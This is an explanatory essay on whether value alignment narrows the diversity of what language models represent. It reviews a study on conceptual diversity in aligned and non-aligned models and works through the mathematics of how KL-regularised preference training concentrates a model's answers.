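# Does value alignment reduce the diversity of what AI models represent?

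## What would it mean for alignment to narrow what a model represents?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this further training is value alignment, the effort to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses these words to mean that a model should help users with their task, not fabricate or mislead, and not cause physical, psychological or social harm.

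Models tend to give more similar answers after alignment than before. How deep the similarity goes is an open question. An aligned model may just have a default answer that it gives unless told otherwise. It may no longer be able to argue for a different answer when a user asks. Or the alternatives may be gone from the model's internal workings, in which case no prompt could bring them back. People use "diversity" for all of these, which probably explains some of the disagreement about whether alignment reduces it.

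### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), compares the output of a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, with that of a model that has also had post-training, which is all the training after that stage. Both were given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, begins with George W. Bush and goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations, and the weekday on which 2009 began. The output of the post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, contains only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

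If many people on the internet have answered the same question differently, next-word training pushes a base model to give each answer about as often as they did. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Position* as a rough analogy, and add that alignment training does not push a model to match those frequencies.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model to imitate example answers written by people or collected from another model. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.), the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. The company's 40 contractors also ranked alternative answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Rankings like these are called preference data.

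Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones the contractors would prefer. The main model then answers a further set of prompts, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards answers that score well. A KL penalty lowers the score as the model moves away from the one it started as. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty, so with a small β the model can move a long way. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, but another model judges the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a check,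 such as whether a sum is correct or whether the answer followed an instruction about its length.

Of these methods, only RLVR has a target that clearly has little to do with values. What SFT and the preference methods instill depends on their data. A contractor may prefer one answer because it is more honest, which is a value, or because its headings are tidier, which is a taste, and both kinds of preference go into the same score. Lambert describes SFT as mostly about format and preference training as mostly about style and hard-to-quantify preferences, though developers have long used preference training for safety as well. Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

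Much current post-training has aims other than value alignment. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a family of open models, and the aims it lists are long-context reasoning, function calling (the use of outside software), coding, instruction following, general chat and recall of knowledge. The Think models go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, while the RL-Zero models get RLVR directly on the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares these branches, which all start from the same base model. So if a post-trained model gives fewer different answers than its base model, value alignment is only one possible cause.

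### Four things "diversity" can mean

A user might write that her parents are in their late seventies and live five hours away, and ask whether she should move back to be near them. Reasonable people disagree about this. Some think children owe ageing parents their presence, while others think an adult's first duties are to her own household and life, and that good parents would say so. Her dilemma resembles the items in *CDEval* (2023), a benchmark of everyday questions, some about family, that each offer two options expressing different cultural orientations.

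Variety by default is the simplest thing to measure. Suppose a researcher asks a model the question a hundred times without hinting at which view to take. If sixty answers lean towards moving and forty towards staying, the model has variety by default. If ninety-eight answers put her own wellbeing first, the model shows default collapse.

Giving varied answers when instructed to is a separate ability. Suppose the researcher now tells the model to answer as someone who believes that children owe their parents daily care. A model with good in-context steerability argues for that view as a believer would, including what the daughter ought to give up. A model with poor steerability mentions duty in its first sentence but is recommending healthy boundaries again by its third.

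Researchers can also test for knowledge that the view exists by showing the model two finished answers and asking which one expresses a duty to parents. The model only has to tell the two apart, without arguing for a view or siding with anyone.

The fourth thing alignment could narrow is the set of concepts encoded in a model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes a text. For example, a pattern in these numbers may correspond to the idea of a duty to parents. Researchers can look for the pattern by training a small classifier on the activations, or they can strengthen it artificially and see whether the model's answers change. The term "internal representation" refers to these encoded concepts, and they are the only one of the four that researchers can't study without access to the inside of the model.

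A loss at one of these levels need not mean a loss at the next. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured the first three separately, and they write of default collapse and loss of steerability that "neither implies the other". They give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but switches as soon as it learns that the user is vegan. A model could conceivably do the opposite, answering the question about the parents differently every time but ignoring instructions about which side to take.

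Steerability can also fail while knowledge survives. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement and distinguished two kinds of failure to adopt a requested view. In a "can't" failure, the model does not identify the answer that fits the view. In a "won't" failure, it identifies that answer when asked but still gives the other one when told to adopt the view. Most failures were of the "can't" sort, but the knowledge appeared to survive even in versions of Llama 3.1 whose steerability and recognition had both fallen close to zero. After brief training on only recognition questions, both measures rose above 90 per cent on questions the models had not seen in training, while their default answers stayed largely the same.

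So a model can keep a strongly one-sided default and still take the other side on request. It is harder to say whether the model had encoded the other side all along. The ability came back quickly, which suggests that much of the necessary material was still there. But Dierking and colleagues did not look at activations, and they point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. The results also depend on the format of the test. Some of their models no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question but could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too.

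A model that can argue for either duty or independence on demand very likely encodes some difference between them, because otherwise it could hardly tell the two answers apart. But a model can also encode a concept that never affects its answers. The effect of a concept can vary with context too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along a single cultural axis shifted answers differently in family, legal and workplace scenarios, and that these differences were large in Gemma and small in Llama. Evidence about how a model handles duty to an employer may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles duty to a mother.

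### What a pluralistic model would do

The four levels describe what a model has or lacks, but not how it should handle disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues offer three answers to that question.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it presents the whole set. The daughter would get the case for moving, the case for staying and probably some arrangements in between, all in one reply. Somebody has to decide what belongs in the set, and a careless choice produces false balance.

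Steerable pluralism is a narrower requirement that the answer M(x, a) to a question x faithfully reflect a given attribute a, such as a religious tradition or a moral theory. One risk is stereotyping, since a prompt like "answer as a Confucian" can lead to caricature. Deciding which attributes to allow also carries risk.

Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer y as often as some reference population G would give it:

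P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

If 70 per cent of G would tell the daughter to move back, about 70 per cent of the model's samples should too. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. For a general assistant, it is much less clear who G should be, and a model that matched G would also express harmful opinions as often as G does. A model can also match the overall distribution while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one favouring an option at 80 per cent and the other at 20, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model's overall figure is still correct, at 50 per cent.

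These aims can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters for measurement. A model that gives the daughter the same balanced survey of views every time would meet the Overton standard, but a researcher who counted how often its answers differ from sample to sample would report a near-total collapse in diversity. Wu and Bodhwani add that a concentrated distribution can be entirely right where the population agrees, and that a spread of answers may reflect unsupported uncertainty instead of real disagreement. A fall in output diversity is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not by itself show that the model serves fewer people. All three definitions are standards for a model's behaviour, not its activations.

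### Three senses of "trade-off"

Someone who says that alignment trades off against diversity may mean that no method could improve alignment without losing some variety. A small part of this is true by definition, because a harmless model must stop suggesting that the daughter talk her parents out of their savings, which leaves one fewer answer. The claim is only interesting if it also covers legitimate views, and a single method that improved alignment while keeping those views available would refute it.

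A weaker claim is that present alignment methods narrow what a model represents, even if alignment itself doesn't require it. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their model's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". When they mixed in updates that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, most of the loss went away without any fall in the contractors' ratings. Most of the loss therefore came from the particular training method rather than from alignment itself. These tests don't measure diversity of perspectives, so the result proves nothing about diversity, but it is a good reason to doubt claims that narrowing is necessary.

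The weakest reading is that value alignment and reduced variety are only correlated. Aligned models may be less varied because of something that usually accompanies value alignment, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on uniform answers from a few sources. In that case, removing the values from the training would not restore any variety.

The question itself began with a mistake of this last kind. In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave oddly repetitive answers, putting far more of its probability on a few outputs than its base model did. The original title named RLHF as the cause. Its author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, and added a correction. An early reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002,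 which was trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, than in RLHF models, some of which had more varied outputs than base models. These were early experiments, but they should have made people more careful about what they said caused the collapse.

Researchers then turned from repeated wording to missing viewpoints. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) contrasted the many perspectives from which early models could write fiction with the consistent personae that alignment research had since made possible. The same year, Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and survey respondents' distributions of answers, with zero meaning the distributions were identical. For American respondents, the distance was 0.43 for the base version of the smaller Llama 2 model they tested and 0.56 for the aligned version. For Gemma, it rose from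 0.36 to 0.52. The aligned version was also further from respondents in nearly all their other comparisons.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) gave the worry its present form in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, a paper for the 2025 meeting of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They wrote of "potential trade-offs" between value alignment and the diversity of models' "conceptual representations". In a plain-language account, *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), they set value alignment against "the diversity of thought and opinion that models represent". "Conceptual representations" seems to refer to what goes on inside a model, while the later phrase could as easily refer to what it says. Their evidence came from the answers of simulated individuals.

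## What did the study that proposed the trade-off measure and find?

Some psychologists and social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. Even a model that reproduces the average human answer could be a poor substitute, because people differ in what they think a simple word means. Murthy, Ullman and Hu measured such differences, which they call conceptual diversity, in groups of simulated people and tested whether alignment reduces them. They repeated two earlier experiments on humans, one of which Murthy had run with other colleagues, on ten open models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

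### Making a population out of one model

To simulate 150 participants with a single model, researchers have to make its answers vary. Murthy and colleagues tried two common ways to do this. The first was to raise the temperature. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. They tested each model family at its default temperature (1.0 for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama, 0.7 for Gemma), then at 1.5 and 2.0.

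The other way was to put a different piece of text before the question for each simulated person. A persona prompt gave the model a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. To check whether personas had an effect that other text didn't, the study also tested passages of similar length on unrelated topics, and the same passages with their words shuffled. Another condition had no added text.

Temperature and prompts produce different kinds of simulated population. If all 150 simulated people get the same question with no preceding prompt, their answers are random samples from the same set of probabilities. The answers may differ a great deal, but no simulated person has a lasting view that the others lack. A prompt can at least give a simulated person something that stays the same from one question to the next.

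### Colours for words

The colour experiment comes from *Shades of confusion* (Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021). Participants saw a word such as "lemon" or "obligation" next to 88 colour chips and clicked the colour they most associated with it. After 40 words, they repeated the same 40. The final data came from 485 people in the United States and covered 200 words, half concrete and half abstract.

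Participants chose a colour for the same word twice, which allows two measures of disagreement. Internal variability is the distance between one person's two choices, and population variability is the average distance between different people's choices. Both are measured in ΔE, a unit based on human colour perception. The eye can't distinguish colours less than 1 apart, and colours near 100 apart are extremely different. Population variability was about 13 for "lemon" and 40 for "absurdity".

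People may disagree about the colour of absurdity for two reasons. Perhaps they all have the same vague sense of it and would choose differently if asked again, in which case one person's two choices should differ, on average, about as much as two strangers' choices. Or perhaps each person has a firm association that others don't share, in which case one person's two choices should be closer together than two strangers'. On a graph of internal variability (within a person) against population variability (between people), a word falls on the diagonal in the first case and off it in the second.

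Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins found that disagreement between people partly reflected individuals' own inconsistency. The more people disagreed about a word, the more individuals varied in their own answers about it, with a correlation of 0.81. But people agreed with themselves more than with one another, which points to real differences between individuals as well.

For the models, Murthy, Ullman and Hu replaced the chips with a request for a hex code, the six-digit notation for colours on web pages. They collected two answers per word from each of 150 simulated people, for 199 of the words. Their score for a word w averages the distance from the diagonal over all S simulated people:

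d_w = (1/S) Σ_s |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population(s)| / √2

Humans scored 15.82 on average, and no model came close at any temperature or with any prompt. Aligned models scored about the same as their non-aligned counterparts or lower, except for the Gemma models in the temperature tests. Unrelated and scrambled passages raised the scores more than personas or temperature did. But if a simulated person gives "obligation" a different colour because scrambled text came first, the difference hardly reflects her own concept of obligation.

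Results for individual words are sometimes more informative than the averages. People chose a wide range of colours for abstract words such as "optimism", but the models gave only a handful. The models also tended to follow stock phrases, making jealousy green and fame gold. The pattern reversed for "skin", for which people mostly chose light tones while OpenChat and its aligned counterpart, Starling, gave a wider range.

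### Testing the colour score on two colours

Suppose there are only two colours, red and blue, 60 units apart, and everyone in a population chooses between them by tossing a coin. Two people's choices then differ half the time, so the population distance is 30. One person's two choices either match, at a distance of 0, or differ, at a distance of 60. Both distances are 30 away from the population distance, so each person contributes 30/√2 and the score is about 21.2.

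In another population, half the people always choose red and the other half always choose blue. The population distance is again 30, the internal distance is 0 for everyone, and the score is again about 21.2.

So the formula as printed gives the same result for a group without any lasting differences as for a group split into two camps. It even scores the coin-tossers above the human baseline. This happens because it takes the absolute value for each person before averaging. The differences are −30 for some coin-tossers and +30 for others, so averaging first would cancel them out and give a score of 0, while the two camps would still score 21.2. Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins had avoided this problem by comparing the averages word by word.

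Murthy, Ullman and Hu may have meant to do the same. In a footnote, they say internal variability is highly unlikely to exceed population variability, especially in a large sample. That is right for averages, but among the coin-tossers, internal variability exceeds population variability for half the individuals. The study's code is public, so anyone can check whether they averaged before or after taking the absolute value.

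If the study used the formula as printed, a model's score could fall just because its answers became more predictable. For example, if the coin is loaded so that everybody picks red nine times out of ten, the score drops from 21.2 to 12.5, even though the population has no individual differences before or after the change. Alignment often makes a model more predictable, so a lower score for the aligned model could reflect only that increase in predictability.

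The temperature results add to this worry. Higher temperatures raised the colour scores slightly, although they can't create lasting differences between simulated people who share one prompt. Sampling error could explain some of the rise, since it would leave a small remainder even if the averaging came first. Plots in the paper's appendix also show the models close to the diagonal in all conditions. This supports the claim that models have far less of this diversity than people do, but it also means that any difference between aligned and non-aligned models would have to be small.

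### Is a penguin more like a finch than a whale is?

The similarity experiment is more convincing. It follows *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,799 people to compare either ten animals or ten American politicians. Each participant had one target, such as "finch", saw all 36 pairs of the other nine items, and chose the item in each pair that was more similar to the target. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, whereas two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

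Marti and colleagues estimated how many different concepts of a finch lay behind these answers by sorting the participants with a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process. The model treats participants as guests who enter a restaurant one at a time, and each table stands for one concept. Each guest either starts a new table or joins an occupied one, with a probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there. With the setting they chose, the tenth guest joins a table of six with probability 6/10 and starts a new table with probability 1/10. Because guests are more likely to join large tables, the process favours a few big groups without fixing their number in advance.

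The seating also has to fit the participants' answers. The model assumes that people at the same table have the same probability of giving a particular answer to each question, and it allows for about as much inconsistency as participants showed on the repeated questions. A computer starts with everyone at one table and repeatedly reseats people based on both the size of each table and how well its members' answers match. The resulting seatings give a probability that the group holds more than one concept. Under the seating rule alone, 90 guests (roughly the number of participants per word) would have only a 1 in 90 chance of all sitting at one table.

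Murthy and colleagues asked their models the same kind of question, with 1,800 simulated participants, and used the probability of more than one concept as their second measure of diversity. Random answers are much less of a problem here than in the colour task, because if everyone answers at random with the same probabilities, one table describes them all. Separate tables appear only when answers are correlated across questions. For example, when judging a finch, some people might consistently go by size and others by whether an animal is a bird.

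The study's human baselines were 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models fell below these, and the estimated probability of multiple concepts was usually very low. A few non-aligned models reached the human level, although according to the abstract no model reached human-like diversity. The aligned models tended to do worse than their non-aligned counterparts, except in the Gemma pair and at some temperature settings.

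The simulated participants still disagreed with one another at least as often as real people did, but their disagreements didn't sort them into groups with distinct concepts. Counting different answers would have missed this, so a measure of output diversity alone can't show whether alignment reduces conceptual diversity.

The models also did not show the human pattern of more diversity for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment may target political concepts more, since people associate these concepts with extreme or emotional language. But the pattern was mostly missing from the non-aligned models too, so alignment cannot be the whole explanation unless those models had already undergone some alignment.

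The human baselines are in doubt. A baseline probability of 0.43 that people hold several concepts implies a probability of 0.57 that everyone shares a single one. Marti and colleagues reported that this second probability was close to zero for every animal and every politician. With 100 people per word, they estimated 5 to 13 concepts for an animal and 9 to 19 for a politician. They also reported a different quantity, the chance that two random people share a concept, which was 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. The later paper attributes its baselines to this work without explaining the discrepancy. If the true human probability of several concepts is close to 1, even the best non-aligned models fell well short of it. The comparison between aligned and non-aligned models doesn't depend on the human figure.

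### How much went missing with alignment

Murthy and colleagues estimated the effect of alignment with a regression for each task, allowing for differences between model families. The coefficient was −0.495 for colours and −0.079 for similarity, both with p < 0.001. The sizes of these coefficients can't be compared directly, because the colour score is a distance on a scale where humans score 15.82 and the similarity score is a probability between 0 and 1.

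The paper does not state whether its coefficients are standardised, meaning expressed in standard deviations. If they are not, alignment lowered the colour score by half a point, or about 3 per cent of the human baseline, and lowered the probability of multiple concepts in the similarity task by about 8 percentage points, against human baselines of 43 and 69 per cent. The similarity result would then be the more important one, despite its smaller coefficient. If they are standardised, alignment lowered the colour score by half a standard deviation, which can't be converted into a share of human diversity without knowing the size of that standard deviation.

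In either case, much of the shortfall was there before the alignment step. None of the non-aligned models reached the human colour score, and most also missed the similarity baselines. The study doesn't establish why. The gap may come from the base models or from the training that taught them to follow instructions, or it may arise because a list of demographic attributes is a poor way to create an individual. Murthy and colleagues raise this last possibility, pointing out that race or gender probably doesn't capture why people's concepts differ.

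### What "aligned" and "non-aligned" meant

The study compared five pairs of models. The authors excluded a model from a task if at least 70 per cent of its answers, averaged over prompts and temperatures, were invalid, for instance because they contained no colour code. This removed Llama from both tasks and Tulu from the colour task.

| Non-aligned model | Aligned model | Feedback used for the aligned model | Pair complete in |
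|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | Starling | AI | both tasks |
| Mistral-Instruct | Zephyr-Mistral | AI | both tasks |
| Gemma-Instruct | Zephyr-Gemma | AI | both tasks |
| Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | human | neither task |
| Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 DPO | AI | similarity only |

That leaves three complete pairs for colours and four for similarity, and the aligned model in each was trained with AI feedback. Llama 2 Chat, the only aligned model listed as trained with human feedback, stayed in the results without its unaligned counterpart. Murthy and colleagues still conclude that alignment to human preferences also reduces conceptual diversity, but this relies on comparing Llama 2 Chat with models that differ from it in more than alignment. The missing counterpart was also the only base model in the study, so no remaining pair compares a base model with a fully post-trained one.

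The very low p-values may give too much confidence, because asking each model about many words under several conditions doesn't increase the number of aligned models tested. In the similarity task, three of the four complete pairs broadly showed the decline, and four coin tosses would give at least three heads about 31 per cent of the time. This comparison ignores how large the differences were, but it shows why testing a few more pairs would strengthen the evidence more than adding a few hundred words.

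The label "non-aligned" is misleading for at least one model, Gemma-Instruct. According to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma* (2024), the developers trained it with SFT and then RLHF based on human raters' preferences. They tuned it for dialogue, instruction following, helpfulness and safety, and chose SFT data to reduce unsafe and invented answers, which is value alignment by any ordinary definition. OpenChat had also gone through a form of reinforcement learning before a separate team turned it into Starling. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge OpenChat's earlier training and treat the two models as one degree of alignment apart.

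This may be why the Gemma pair was the exception. If RLHF had already made Gemma-Instruct less diverse, comparing it with another preference-trained model would show little or no further loss, and the study would underestimate the effect of alignment. But the Gemma result is just as compatible with alignment having no effect.

Some pairs also differ in more than their preference training. Starling continues the training of OpenChat, and Tulu 2 DPO continues that of Tulu 2. Each Zephyr model instead starts from the same base model as the instruction-tuned model beside it in the table and is trained separately, on different example answers. A difference between Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral may therefore come from the example answers rather than the preference training.

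The study also doesn't separate preferences about values from preferences about general quality, which usually go into the same score. The Gemma developers also mixed the two when they chose their SFT data. They compared candidate models on prompts covering instruction following, factual accuracy, creativity and safety, only some of which concern values.

Also, neither task is about values. This has an advantage, because raters presumably had no interest in making every model associate "obligation" with the same colour, so a loss of diversity there would be an unintended side effect. But agreement about colours and finches is weak evidence about moral disagreement. A model could easily associate duty with a single shade of grey and still explain why one daughter moves back in with her parents and another doesn't.

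The persona prompts come closest to testing whether a model can adopt another view on request. But the scores measured only whether the simulated people differed from one another, not whether a simulated retired farmer from Iowa answered as a real one would. The researchers inferred concepts from the models' answers, as psychologists must with human participants, and did not examine the models' activations.

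Murthy and colleagues also note that they tested only small models and two broad kinds of alignment, in English, and compared the models with people in the United States or data collected by researchers there. They describe their tasks as relatively simple and leave open whether larger models, or models trained on other preference data, would behave the same way. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication of both tasks on larger or newer models.

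## Why would preference training concentrate a model's answers?

Murthy and colleagues mostly found less diversity in models with more preference training, but their comparisons could not show how the training might have caused it. The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect some loss. The training objective determines how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer. With common settings, that model would almost always give an answer that raters only modestly prefer.

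### What a perfectly trained model would do

Take the woman who asks whether to move back near her parents. Call her question x and a possible answer y. The starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, gives this answer with probability π_ref(y | x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y | x). The reward model's score for the answer is r(x, y). RLHF searches for the π that maximises

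E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those answers. It is zero if the trained model gives every answer as often as the starting model did, and positive otherwise.

To find the optimum, leave out x for brevity and write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β). The objective becomes

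−β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Perfect training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

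Under this formula, every answer that the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be so small that no user ever sees the answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which is true only in the narrow sense that no answer is ruled out completely.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability p that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the two scores:

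p = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Solving for the scores gives r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log(p / (1 − p)). If 60 per cent of raters prefer the advice to move and 40 per cent prefer the advice to stay, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Putting this gap into the formula for π* gives the odds between the two answers after training:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gave both answers equally often. At β = 1, the trained model recommends moving 60 per cent of the time, as often as raters preferred it, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A β of 0.5 squares those odds, which increases the share to about 69 per cent. A β of 0.1 raises the original odds to the tenth power, which increases the share to about 98 per cent.

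| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty is too small to stop a model from dropping an answer. A model that starts with two equally likely answers and stops giving one of them has a KL divergence of only log 2, about 0.69, from its starting point. At β = 0.1 this lowers the reward by 0.07, while always giving the 60 per cent favourite raises it by 0.20. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.69, far more than the gain.

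*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) relates the probability of an answer after training to the share of raters who prefer it. If a share p of raters prefers y to the only alternative, the optimally trained model gives y with a probability proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β). Typical values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, according to the paper, so training raises the raters' shares to between the tenth and the hundredth power. With more than two answers, p is the share of people who like each answer best. In the paper's hypothetical survey on how to reduce income inequality, 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the model was equally likely to give each answer before training, then at β = 0.1 the optimally trained model would choose the minimum wage more than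 99.99 per cent of the time.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this because it uses a single coefficient, β, to reward both varied answers and answers that were likely under the starting model. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from its starting point therefore also weakens the reward for variety, so Slocum and colleagues propose setting the two separately. Removing the penalty would concentrate answers further. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that without any penalty, a 51 to 49 preference leads the model to give only the majority's answer.

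### What the majority result assumes

The calculation assumes that the reward model recovers the raters' shares exactly. With more than two answers, it also assumes that a single score per answer can account for everyone's choices. This second assumption fails if raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A single score also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. A 60/40 split could mean that 60 per cent of raters always favour moving and the rest always favour staying, or that every rater picks moving six times out of ten. Both cases produce the same gap of 0.41, so even at β = 1, where the model reproduces the overall split, it cannot learn from these comparisons whether there were two camps.

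Amplifying the majority's choices is good if the minority's choices are mostly mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time. Researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error, and if so, a sharper model works a bit like a majority vote. Amplifying the majority does harm when the minority have reasons for their view.

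The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because only their ratio enters the formula. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The scale can also change during training. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) describes how some algorithms sample a group of answers to the same question, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If a large group splits evenly between two answers, this makes the gap between their rewards about 2, however small it was before. A gap of 2 corresponds to a preference of 88 to 12, so a 51 to 49 preference could have the same initial effect on training as a far stronger one.

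Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models with ordinary RLHF and measured entropy, which is higher when a model's wording is less predictable. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduced entropy from 1.05 to 0.92 in Llama-2-7B and left it about the same in OPT-1.3B. These changes are much smaller than the jump from 60 to 98 per cent in the two-answer example, but the comparison is loose because long answers have so many possible wordings. Slocum and colleagues found a clearer sign of amplification. After DPO at β = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's probabilities on two multiple-choice tests became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

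### When the starting model already leans one way

So far, the starting model has been equally likely to give either answer. If it favors one, variety can suffer even at β = 1 and with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which one side's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model because the starting model almost never gave that side's answer.

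Suppose the starting model tells the daughter to stay 99 times out of 100, while 60 per cent of raters prefer the advice to move. At β = 1, the trained model recommends moving only 1.5 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues worry about minority opinions, but here the model rarely gives the advice that the majority of raters prefer.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a smaller β makes the bias more severe. That holds from an even start, but in this example lowering β helps at first. At β = 0.1 the model recommends moving 37 per cent of the time, fairly close to the raters' 60. At β = 0.05 the figure is 97 per cent, and now the other answer has nearly gone. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the condition under which two answers end up equally likely:

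r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

For the daughter's question this happens at β ≈ 0.088. Both answers keep a share of at least 10 per cent only if β lies between about 0.06 and 0.17. A question with a different starting split or a different preference among raters would have a different range. Developers normally use one β for all questions, so whether it falls within a given question's range is a matter of luck.

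To test how often starting models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers from the starting model for each prompt in their data and compared their probabilities. Very often, one answer had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If so, much of the imbalance is between long and short answers, which may well give the same advice.

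The SFT stage is a more worrying source of imbalance. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose outputs fall into several clusters. If the training examples come from only some of the clusters, the optimum for SFT gives the others a weight of exactly zero. So SFT on answers that all advise staying could, in theory, remove the advice to move more completely than preference training with a KL penalty would. However, *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* explains that SFT heavily penalises a model for dropping anything that does occur in the examples.

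### When the answers are equally good

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that common settings give RLHF a target with a single peak, so a model that is trained successfully concentrates on one answer or a cluster of similar ones. One such setting is a weak penalty (a small β) combined with unequal rewards. They describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

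Their other case is equal rewards, as in RLVR, where every correct answer typically scores 1 and every incorrect one scores 0. The factor exp(reward/β) is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative proportions stay as they were in the starting model. If the starting model produced one valid proof fifteen times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β.

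GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-scoring answer to have a high probability, but the starting model did not meet that standard either. Equal rewards are fairly reassuring about whether alignment *reduces* variety, since the optimum preserves the existing variety among good answers and removes only the bad ones.

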